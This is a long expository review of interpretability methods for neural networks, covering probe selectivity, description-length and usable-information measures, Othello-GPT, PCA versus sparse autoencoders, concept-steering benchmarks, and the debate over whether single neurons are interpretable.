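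They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its slightly better score is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably improve selectivity, whereas cutting the hidden layer to 10 units did. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe is more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the word's identity easier to access,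 which helps with both tasks.

Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a large part of knowing a language. They also point out that a lookup table is the ideal solution to the control task, and that real words, unlike those in the control task, can have more than one part of speech. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity misleads. Its probe, which gives the language model the task through a prompt, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other evidence in the same paper indicated the opposite.

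The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption behind control tasks that hidden states cannot encode random labels. Hidden states do encode them, because each label is a function of the word and the hidden state contains the word. The mutual information between the hidden state and the random label therefore equals the label's full entropy, and a probe that reaches 100% accuracy measures it correctly. Selectivity is better understood as comparing how easily one kind of probe learns two variables that the layer encodes.

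Controls remain useful when they target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so only position can help predict them. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

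### The cost of learning

Another answer to Pimentel and colleagues is to include what the probe has to learn in its score. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, do this by treating probing as a communication problem. In the setting as *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes it, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe, each label takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe gives that label. But Bob starts without a trained probe, so the message also needs bits to account for the probe.

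Alice can send the probe explicitly, which takes more bits if the probe is more complex. Alternatively, she and the receiver can use an online code, in which both train the same probe on the labels sent so far and Alice uses it to encode the next block. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives a rule for the online code in which each step adds the surprisal of the next label under the probe trained on the earlier labels.

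In an invented example, 1,000 labels are each equally likely to be one of two values. Sending them without the hidden states would take 1,000 bits.

| Labels sent | Layer 1, bits per label | Layer 2, bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101 to 200 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 201 to 400 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 401 to 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total bits | 200 | 350 |

The fully trained probes have the same loss, so the ordinary bound is the same across the layers. The description length is shorter for layer 1 because the probe needs fewer examples there. Random tags need no separate penalty, since each word's tag must be encoded in full the first time the word appears. Voita and Titov report that description lengths were more informative and more stable than standard probe scores.

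Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, turned the dependence on data into a definition. They treat the probe as an agent with prior beliefs, which it updates on N labelled examples d. Bayesian mutual information is

I(M→E | d) = H(E | d) − H(E | M, d),

where both terms are cross-entropies, the average loss of the agent's current predictions without and with the hidden state. On average, the online code is the sum of the second term as N grows, provided that the probe updates after every label.

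This quantity can be negative. Suppose E and M are independent fair coin flips, but the agent starts out believing that they match with probability 2/3. Without M, it predicts 50–50 and its expected loss is 1 bit. With M, its expected loss is ½ log₂(3/2) + ½ log₂ 3 = 1.08 bits, so M increases its loss by 0.08 bits. Shannon's mutual information is zero here because it is calculated from the true probabilities, not the agent's beliefs. Pimentel and Cotterell found the same effect with real data. When the agent had very few examples, it predicted worse with BERT's large vectors than without them. With unlimited data, the measure converges to Shannon's mutual information if the true distribution is among the agent's possible beliefs. The result about BERT and the sentence is thus the limit of a learning curve, and differences between representations appear earlier on the curve.

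### Usable information

If the agent's possible beliefs do not include the true distribution, Bayesian mutual information converges to a different quantity, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020. Their usable information, or V-information, fixes a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and assumes enough data to find the best member. It is

I_V(M→E) = H_V(E) − H_V(E|M).

H_V(E|M) is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in V achieves when it receives the hidden state M. H_V(E) is the lowest it achieves with an empty input, when it can only learn how common each value of E is. V must allow a predictor to ignore its input, so the usable information, H_V(E) − H_V(E|M), is never negative. If V contains every function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

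Usable information can differ from Shannon information, as in the second section's layer (5A, 0.5B). Let the target be the product C = A·B, and let V be the set of logistic probes, which turn a weighted sum of the units into a probability. The best logistic probe for C gives every hidden state a probability of ½. Its loss is 1 bit, the same as for a prediction made without the hidden state, so the usable information is zero although the Shannon information is 1 bit. If the next layer has a unit that computes A·B, a logistic probe on that layer predicts C almost perfectly and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

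Usable information can increase when data is processed, so it violates the data-processing inequality by design. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) explains this with encryption. Suppose a family of models can learn to translate English sentences into French. Encrypting the English with a fixed key leaves its Shannon information about the French unchanged, but the models can no longer translate it, so the usable information falls. Decrypting the text raises it again. The extra bits come from the key, which is part of the decrypting function, not the text. Similarly, a trained network's weights can make a property readable that the input contained only in scrambled form.

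Usable information gives probing a sensible purpose, but the result depends on V, the family of probes allowed. One defensible choice is to match V to the part of the network that receives the hidden state. A language model's last hidden state feeds a linear readout, so linear probes are a natural family there. In earlier layers, linear probes can underestimate the usable information because the next layer also contains nonlinear units. When V is very large, training is not guaranteed to find the best predictor, as Frey and Ethayarajh note.

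### Grading the features of a vision network

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) used linear usable information to study how much computation a network needs for each of its features. They wrote the hidden states in the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, an image classifier, as weighted sums of 10,000 learned directions, about five times the number of units in the layer. Each direction's weight is a feature. Using 20,000 images, they measured how well a linear probe could predict each feature from every earlier stage of the network.

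The paper's complexity score is 1 minus the average usable information across the stages. A high score means the feature becomes readable only in the late stages, although one sentence in the paper gives the opposite interpretation. Shannon information would not show when a feature becomes readable, because every stage determines all 10,000 features.

The simplest features respond to lines, watermarks and colours such as those of sky and sea. The most complex include ones that respond to ears, whiskers and insect legs. Simple features appeared early in training, before complex ones, and tended to travel through the residual connections. Fel and colleagues found that complex features generally mattered less to the network's decisions, and that important features became readable in earlier layers as training went on.

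In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, PCA hid a hard feature that was exactly as important as the easy one. Fel's results suggest that this is not typical of an image classifier. But the method used to find the 10,000 features minimises squared error, as PCA does, so it may have missed complex features with little variance. The complexity score also assumes that each stage of the network makes a feature as linearly readable as it can. As Fel and colleagues acknowledge, the score overstates a feature's complexity if the network first represents it in a nonlinear form.

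### Othello and the choice of world variable

The best-known disagreement between linear and nonlinear probes turned out to be about E. In the board game Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on 64 squares and flipping the opponent's discs. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. It never received a picture of the board or the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves almost without error. They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, and probes with a hidden layer only 1.7%. The network seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

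In 2023, Nanda and colleagues replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. With these labels, linear probes were right about 99% of the time in the later layers.

Let T be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let P be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is "mine" when P·T = +1. If the network has one direction for P·T and another for P, the colour is their product, T = P·(P·T). As with C = A·B, a linear probe cannot compute this product but a nonlinear probe can, which explains the nonlinear probe's success. The players nearly always alternate, so the direction for "mine" indicates black on one move and white on the next, and the two cancel out over a whole game. A linear probe can still recognise empty squares. If half the squares are empty on average, getting those right and guessing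 the colours gives about 75% accuracy, not far from what Li and colleagues measured.

The two descriptions of the board contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is, so Shannon's measure doesn't favor either, but their linear usable information differs greatly. A linear probe may therefore score poorly only because the investigator's description of the variable differs from the network's. A high score from a nonlinear probe doesn't show that the network's format is nonlinear, since the probe may be converting one description into the other.

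The rules of the task can suggest which description to try. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player to move, and the rule is the same for both colours, so a network that uses "mine" and "yours" needs to learn it only once. But investigators shouldn't just redefine E until a linear probe succeeds. If E is "unit 7 is positive", a linear probe will be perfect on any network. "Mine" and "yours" are convincing because they can be defined briefly in terms of the game, without mentioning the network.

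### Information the model's own readout misses

A language model has its own linear readout of its last hidden state. This readout is a matrix with one row per token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the hidden state. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares this readout with probes during training, using the Pythia models, whose developers published many versions saved during training. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model should prefer "are" to "is", which requires information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

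In Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe on the hidden states could identify almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural by step 512, less than half a percent of the way through training. The model's own readout was still at chance in distinguishing the singular verb from the plural one. He and colleagues also applied readouts from other intermediate training steps to the same hidden states, and these were at chance too. Probes given only the prompt's tokens, or random numbers instead of hidden states, stayed near chance, so the probe's accuracy depended on information in the hidden states.

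The probe and the model's readout are both linear, but the probe can learn any direction, while the readout can compare "are" with "is" only along the difference between their two rows in its weight matrix. Until the hidden states or the rows change so that the probe's direction lines up with this difference, a linear probe can use the information but the readout cannot.

Some of the gap between probe and output seems to come from a readout that learns too slowly. He and colleagues trained three small models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. On a task of predicting how common the next token is, the gap closed by step 2,048 in the model with the lowest rate and by step 1,024 in the other two. All three models had nearly equal final losses. This is modest evidence because each model was trained only once.

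Applying the final readout to hidden states from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B gave a less clear result. Accuracy on the verbs rose from 80.0% to 92.5%, but the model's coordinates may rotate during training. When He and colleagues rotated the final readout to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. The improvement therefore depends on how one aligns the two sets of coordinates, whereas the probe requires no alignment.

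### Boxes and scenes

Probes can also fail to find information that one would expect a model to keep. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave models a description of seven boxes and their contents, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and asked for the contents of one box. For each of 100 possible objects, a linear probe on the last token's hidden state predicted which box the object was in, if any. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were less than 30% accurate in CodeLlama-13B, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes that predicted only whether an object was in the box the model was asked about reached nearly 90%, compared with 50% by chance.

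Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers what it needs once the question names a box, rather than keeping a running record of all the boxes. To test whether the model updates the named box's contents step by step through its layers, they also trained probes for that box's earlier contents. The earlier contents did not become readable in earlier layers than the final contents, though they should have if the layers carried out the instructions in order.

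The conclusion fits both results, but the low score alone would not establish it. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last hidden state almost always determines the whole prompt, and therefore the contents of every box. The probes show that this information is not linearly readable as "object 57 is in box 3". As with Othello-GPT, another description might work better. Position in the text would be an obvious one to try, because Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models linked objects to boxes by their order in the text.

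In images, information that a question doesn't ask for can be easy to read out. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models scenes of three to ten simple objects and asked questions with one-word answers, such as "Is there a blue sphere?" Linear probes on the best layer recovered nearly every attribute of the scene almost perfectly, including the sphere's material and the number of objects in the background. Only the sphere's position was harder to recover. This is consistent with the result about boxes, because a colour is visible in the input, whereas a model has to work out a box's final contents.

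Fedzechkina and colleagues then probed the output scores. The scores for "yes" and "no" mainly contained information that affects the answer, such as the amount of noise added to the image. Probes given the scores of more of the highest-scoring tokens could also recover the sphere's size and material. All the information in these scores comes from the last hidden state, so the readout had made most of the scene hard to recover but had not discarded all the irrelevant information.

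### When removing layers raises the estimate

A final case shows the problem with calling a probe's result mutual information. In *TELL-TALE*, Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025) delete whole layers from a trained language model one at a time, each time choosing the deletion that works best on a particular task. This can improve the model. Removing the third layer of LLaMA 3.1 8B raised its score on a set of hard arithmetic problems from 39% to 59%.

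To find out why, they trained a classifier to estimate the mutual information between each layer's hidden states and the correct answer. The estimate dropped sharply at several layers. Deleting the layers their method selected raised the estimate at the next remaining layer, which suggested that the deleted layers had been bottlenecks.

Deleting a layer cannot raise the true mutual information if that layer kept different states distinct. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that transformers almost never merge different prompts, so the true value should be the same before and after the deletion. The classifier's lower bound rose because the answer had become easier for the classifier to read.

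Even with that reading, the estimate of mutual information does not explain which layer deletions help. When Naim and colleagues deleted every layer at which the estimate fell, the model performed very poorly. In *TAPIOCA*, Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) report that some of the layers whose deletion helped had raised the estimate, and they reject mutual information as the explanation.

One proposed explanation for why deleting layers can improve a model's performance is geometric. In a model fine-tuned on mathematics, deleting layers did not help on mathematics problems like those it had trained on, but raised its score on a different test from 36.7% to 44.1%. Some layers pushed the hidden states much further apart on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, and deleting these layers brought the distances back towards normal.

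One of their experiments separates this from information loss. They fitted a linear approximation to layer 23, kept the layer, and inserted the inverse of the approximation after it. By the data-processing inequality, the inserted step cannot restore anything that layer 23 destroyed. But accuracy on high-school mathematics questions rose from 36.0% to 37.5%, close to the 37.8% that the model reached with the layer deleted. The differences are small but consistent with the theorem, and they suggest that the later layers benefited from a change in the form of the information, not in its amount.

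## Principal components and other linear decompositions in large language models

A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, so PCA can describe it with at most 4,096 perpendicular directions. A model that can discuss chemistry, football and tax law may well need more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent the larger number of features by using directions that are not all perpendicular. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as the approximately linear representation of more features than activation space has dimensions.

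Two units can represent three features. Suppose the features have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart, and each input contains exactly one feature, with all three equally likely. The hidden state then determines the feature, so the mutual information between them is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. A rectified linear unit in the next layer can detect the first feature by taking the dot product of the hidden state with (1, 0). The dot product is 1 if that feature is present and −0.5 otherwise, and the unit turns the negative value into 0.

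If the first two features occur together, the hidden state is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and the same kind of unit gives 0.5 for each instead of 1. Overlapping directions therefore work best when few features are active at a time. Features also interfere less in larger layers, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units.

PCA can't find the three features. The hidden states have a variance of 0.5 in every direction, so the two eigenvalues are equal and any two perpendicular directions can serve as the principal components. Two components also can't match three feature directions.

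Polysemanticity, in which a single unit responds to several unrelated things, is easy to confuse with superposition but can occur without it. Both units in the first section's two-unit layer were polysemantic, since each responded to size and to drift. But the layer had no superposition, because the two features fit into two dimensions without overlapping, and PCA recovered them.

### How a sparse autoencoder differs from PCA

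A sparse autoencoder can learn more directions than there are units, and the directions need not be perpendicular. For a hidden state m, it computes an activation for each of its K features,

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·m + bᵢ),

and reconstructs the hidden state as a weighted sum of learned directions dᵢ plus a constant vector c:

m̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖m − m̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

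The first term is the squared reconstruction error, as in PCA. The second is a penalty, with strength λ, that keeps most features at zero for any given input. The directions dᵢ have length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the feature activations.

In the example with three features, an autoencoder can reconstruct every hidden state exactly using either the three true directions or the two axes and their opposites, so the squared error is the same for both. The activations sum to 1 with the true directions and to 1.24 on average with the axes and their opposites. The penalty is therefore lower for the true directions, and training favors them.

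The squared error still favours features with high variance. Take a rare feature that is present in a share p of the inputs, with strength s, in a direction perpendicular to all the others. Without a direction for it, the autoencoder has an error of s² whenever the feature is present. With one, it pays (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = s − λ/2. The average saving is

p(s − λ/2)².

If two equally rare features have strengths of 10 and 1, the strong one has 100 times the variance of the weak one. With λ = 1, the reductions in loss from representing them are proportional to 9.5² and 0.5², a ratio of 361. The penalty therefore favors strong features even more than PCA does, and a feature with a strength below λ/2 gets no direction. An autoencoder can represent many more features than PCA, but a weak feature like the hard one in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments can still be left out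 in favor of stronger ones.

### Detecting and steering concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, it took 500 concepts from the published labels of a sparse autoencoder's features. A language model wrote 144 training texts per concept, half with the concept and half without. The test texts included difficult cases that used a related word in a different sense.

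Most methods produced one direction per concept from the training texts. Difference in means, the simplest, subtracts the average hidden state for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. For PCA, Wu and colleagues used the first principal component of the hidden states for texts with the concept. For the sparse autoencoder, they used the feature whose label named the concept. In a second version, they used the feature that best separated training texts with the concept from those without it.

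Detection is measured by the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The steering test adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden states while the model follows an unrelated instruction. Another language model then rates the response from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which are the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

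| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' method, which trains a single direction for both detection and steering. PCA came last in this table at detection and close to last at steering. PCA's detection got much worse when only about 1% of the test texts contained the concept, as might happen in ordinary text.

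Wu and colleagues applied PCA in a way that put it at a disadvantage. They centred the hidden states of the texts with the concept, which removes anything the concept adds equally to all of them, and difference in means measures this shared addition. They report that including the texts without the concept made no significant difference. With those texts included, the concept does add variance, but it becomes the first component only if it outweighs everything else that varies between texts, which is unlikely for each of 500 different concepts.

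The autoencoder's low detection score is mostly due to its feature labels. Using the training texts rather than the labels to choose the feature raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917 without changing the autoencoder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. But a classifier that only counts words did almost as well, so a high detection score on these texts is weak evidence that a method finds abstract concepts.

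The linear probe detected concepts nearly as well as the best method but steered worse than PCA. One possible reason is that a probe's direction can include units that only help cancel noise. Suppose unit 1 holds the concept plus some noise and unit 2 holds only the same noise. The best probe subtracts unit 2 from unit 1, so its direction is (1, −1). Steering along this direction also changes unit 2, which has nothing to do with the concept. Difference in means gives the direction (1, 0), so steering along it changes only the concept.

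In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark underrated sparse autoencoders. With a supervised procedure for selecting and labelling features, autoencoders nearly matched LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. In Wu and colleagues' tests, LoRA had a steering score of 0.615, far above the autoencoders' 0.165 but below prompting. The autoencoders therefore contained much better steering directions than their original labels indicated, but finding them required the kind of supervision that autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary.

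### Locating a variable in the model

Another benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), lets PCA use more than one direction. It tests whether a set of features plays the role of one variable in the steps a model is hypothesized to follow when computing its answer. For addition, the variable might be the carry from the units digits, which is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47. If certain features hold the carry, copying their values from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42.

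Shafran and colleagues used this benchmark for their regions, with the same score and learned mask as here. The mask selects which principal components, autoencoder features or plain units of the hidden state to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns new perpendicular directions that make the swaps succeed, so it uses supervision to construct the directions as well as select them. The table gives averages over layers for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first two variables come from multiple-choice science questions.

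| Method | Answer letter (Gemma / Llama) | Position of answer (Gemma / Llama) | Carried 1 (Gemma / Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 / 88 | 76 / 74 | 31 / 54 |
| Plain units | 82 / 85 | 63 / 69 | 33 / 47 |
| Principal components | 78 / 84 | 64 / 72 | 32 / 37 |
| Autoencoder features | 70 / 74 | 54 / 55 | 32 / 38 |

Principal components scored 8 to 17 points higher than autoencoder features on the science questions and matched them on addition. Autoencoder features scored two or three points higher on the facts about places from the earlier section on regions. Mueller and colleagues conclude that autoencoder features are no better than plain units.

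The results don't contradict AxBench, because the mask can combine many components, whatever their variance. A full set of principal components is only a rotation of the hidden state, as the second section explained, so it loses no information. This test therefore provides little evidence about PCA's ranking of directions, which misleads people who look only at the first few components. The plain units did about as well as the components, so the rotation brought no consistent benefit either.

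The scores for the carried 1 may also be low because the model does not add by carrying. In that case, no set of features can play the role of the carry, and even a perfect method would score badly.

Later methods have done better than autoencoders, but not always better than plain units. On simple multiple-choice questions in Gemma, Shafran and colleagues' regions scored slightly below the mask over plain units. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition on the same benchmark, reports substantial improvements from methods that transform the hidden state nonlinearly. However, a flexible transformation, like a powerful probe, may do some of the computation itself, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a better description of the model's own format.

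### Days of the week on a circle

Linear decompositions assume that each feature has its own direction, and that an activation's position along that direction measures how much of the feature is present. Days of the week don't fit this assumption well, because Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle and the months of the year in another.

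The circles, including the one for the days of the week, were found by combining a sparse autoencoder with PCA. Similar autoencoder directions were grouped, the hidden states were reconstructed from one group at a time, and PCA was run on each reconstruction. An autoencoder alone can give each day its own direction, which leaves the order of the days visible only in the angles between directions. PCA on ordinary hidden states would probably miss the circle, because the day of the week accounts for very little of the variation in general text.

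PCA can find the right plane even when its individual components have no meaning on their own. For example, it takes two components to represent seven points spaced evenly around a circle, but the points have the same variance in every direction of the plane, so the two axes can point anywhere in it, as with the three features above.

A circle in a PCA plot is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose each day's hidden state is the sum of two vectors, one shared with the day before and one shared with the day after, and that all seven shared vectors are perpendicular and equally long. The seven hidden states then spread over six dimensions around their mean, and none of this was designed as a circle. The similarity of two days depends only on how far apart they are in the week, so the calculation for smoothed noise in the section on known features applies. The first two components are a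 sine and a cosine with a period of one week. Together they explain 65% of the variance, and plotting the days on them gives a perfect circle.

The PCA plot alone could not show whether the models calculate with the circle, so Engels and colleagues intervened on it in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Both models can answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and the interventions provided evidence that they use the circle to do so.

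### Single neurons as a basis

The circle of days also shows how much the information in a single direction depends on the choice of axes. The plane determines which day it is, so it carries log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits about the day. If the first axis points exactly at Monday, the other six days form pairs with equal coordinates on that axis, and the axis alone carries only 1.95 bits. Turning the axis by a few degrees gives all seven days different coordinates, and the axis then carries all 2.81 bits. A rotation is invertible, so it doesn't change the mutual information between the whole plane and the day. Anyone who describes what single directions mean therefore needs a reason other than this mutual information for choosing them.

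One such reason comes from how the network is built. In each layer of a transformer, a block called an MLP computes the activations of many neurons and adds the result to the residual stream, the running vector that passes from layer to layer. The hidden states in the two benchmarks come from this stream. Its axes have little significance, because one could rotate them, adjust the surrounding weights and get essentially the same outputs. Inside the MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the axes there would generally change what the network computes.

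For years, most researchers thought neurons in language models were too polysemantic to study one by one. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Only a little over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8. For 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, the explanation captured over half the variance of the neuron's activations.

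Several groups challenged this view in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoder features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) studied "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, where a pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activations. It estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

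Cammarata, who worked on the 2023 project and helped to establish the older view, now thinks that most apparent polysemanticity comes from generalisation, in which a neuron branches out from one meaning into related ones as it develops. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A famous neuron in the vision network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars seems to detect a V shape.

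The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on which activations an investigator ignores as too weak. Including weak activations mostly adds related topics. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the figure a rough pointer and the essay a working hypothesis.

As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*, the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a direct comparison. Both the models and the criteria differ. A neuron can have one main meaning even if a short description fails to predict half the variance of its activations. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata judged about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL, the original model, to have one main meaning. This removes the difference in models but not in criteria.

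*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, reports that disabling the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This gives some justification for concentrating on strong activations. The paper also tests neuron descriptions by what they predict. Using only a neuron's description, another model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

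A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from disabling the neuron. The descriptions capture much, but not all, of what the neurons do, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds the name "John" to the output (the program is called John the Ripper), which connects two inputs that otherwise seem unrelated.

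Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different concepts in different contexts, so this does not show that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts.

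In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Supervised directions also outperformed PCA and label-selected autoencoder features at detection in AxBench.

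Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found Cammarata's work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda objects that Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also worries that explaining part of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture. In an example that Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a dangerous plan only when it is active at the same time as a neuron for socks.

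Nanda's example is a case of synergy, like the product of A and B in the second section. A complete list of what each neuron represents on its own would leave out such variables, so an investigator would have to look for them in combinations of neurons.

Even if every neuron had a single meaning, the residual stream would still have too many features for PCA. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons per layer but only 1,600 dimensions in its residual stream. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by its activation, so the neurons of one layer alone write in four times as many directions as the stream has dimensions. If their meanings are distinct, the stream contains superposition as defined at the start of this section, and at most 1,600 of those directions could be perpendicular to each other.

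## Whether a network uses the information it carries

A computer with a camera searches a shipping container for an object and stores the object's position in its memory. Over many runs with the object in different places, the memory has high mutual information with the position. But the light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's casing, where it excites electrons and breaks chemical bonds. These microscopic traces may carry as much information about the object as the memory does, yet nobody would say the casing knows where the object is.

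Alex Flint gave this example in 2021, in a series of essays in which he looked for a physical definition of knowledge. One reader replied that the traces would vanish under coarser measurement. We can still read the position from memory if we round every cell to 0 or 1, but reading it from the casing requires a record of individual electrons. Another reader added that unknown background factors also affect the light, so the traces are informative only to someone who already knows about those factors.

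Both replies distinguish the memory from the casing, but neither tests whether the network uses the information. For example, in the second section's layer (5A, 0.5B), making the bins coarser removes information about B before information about A, even if the network outputs the sign of unit 2, which depends only on B.

According to a third reply, the casing has the information, but information is accessible only if it helps the system pursue some goal. Flint agreed that usefulness matters but asked how to define a goal. Defining one is easier for a trained network, because the training task supplies a goal and the output shows how well the network pursues it.

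Flint's *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), a later essay in the series, tries to turn the idea into a test. One go-kart uses a camera to plan for the turn ahead. Another drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course, while recording all its sensor data on a hard drive. The second go-kart has more mutual information with the track. The test is to freeze the world as each go-kart enters a right turn and replace the turn with a left one. The planning go-kart then drives worse than if it had approached a left turn normally, because its internal state is prepared for a right turn. The recording go-kart drives exactly as it would have if the turn had been a left one all along.

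Flint also gives a counterexample in which a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coast and then the ship sinks. Nobody acts on the map, so by this test there was no knowledge aboard, which seems wrong. A commenter suggested that people call the map knowledge because they expect that someone could read it. In the terms used here, the ship carried information that nobody used, and there is no need to decide whether "knowledge" means carrying information or using it.

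Flint's test holds the internal state fixed and changes the world around it, whereas experiments on networks usually hold the input fixed and change the hidden state.

### What philosophers add to information

*Representation in large language models* proposes four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent a feature of the world:

1. The state carries information about the feature.
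2. The system can exploit this information.
3. Exploiting it enables behaviour related to the feature that survives small changes in circumstances.
4. The state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour.

A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink the printer had available. A driver choosing a route uses only its information about the streets, so for the driver the map represents only the streets.

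The paper draws on two earlier accounts. Cao (2022) holds that changing a representation should change later behaviour in ways that make sense given its supposed content. Shea (2018) holds that correct representations explain why behaviour succeeds and incorrect ones explain why it fails. The paper argues that Shea's account ties representation too closely to success. A driver who always reads an accurate map upside down will get lost, but is still using the map. Experimenters should therefore look for any change in the output that fits the supposed content, not only a fall in accuracy.

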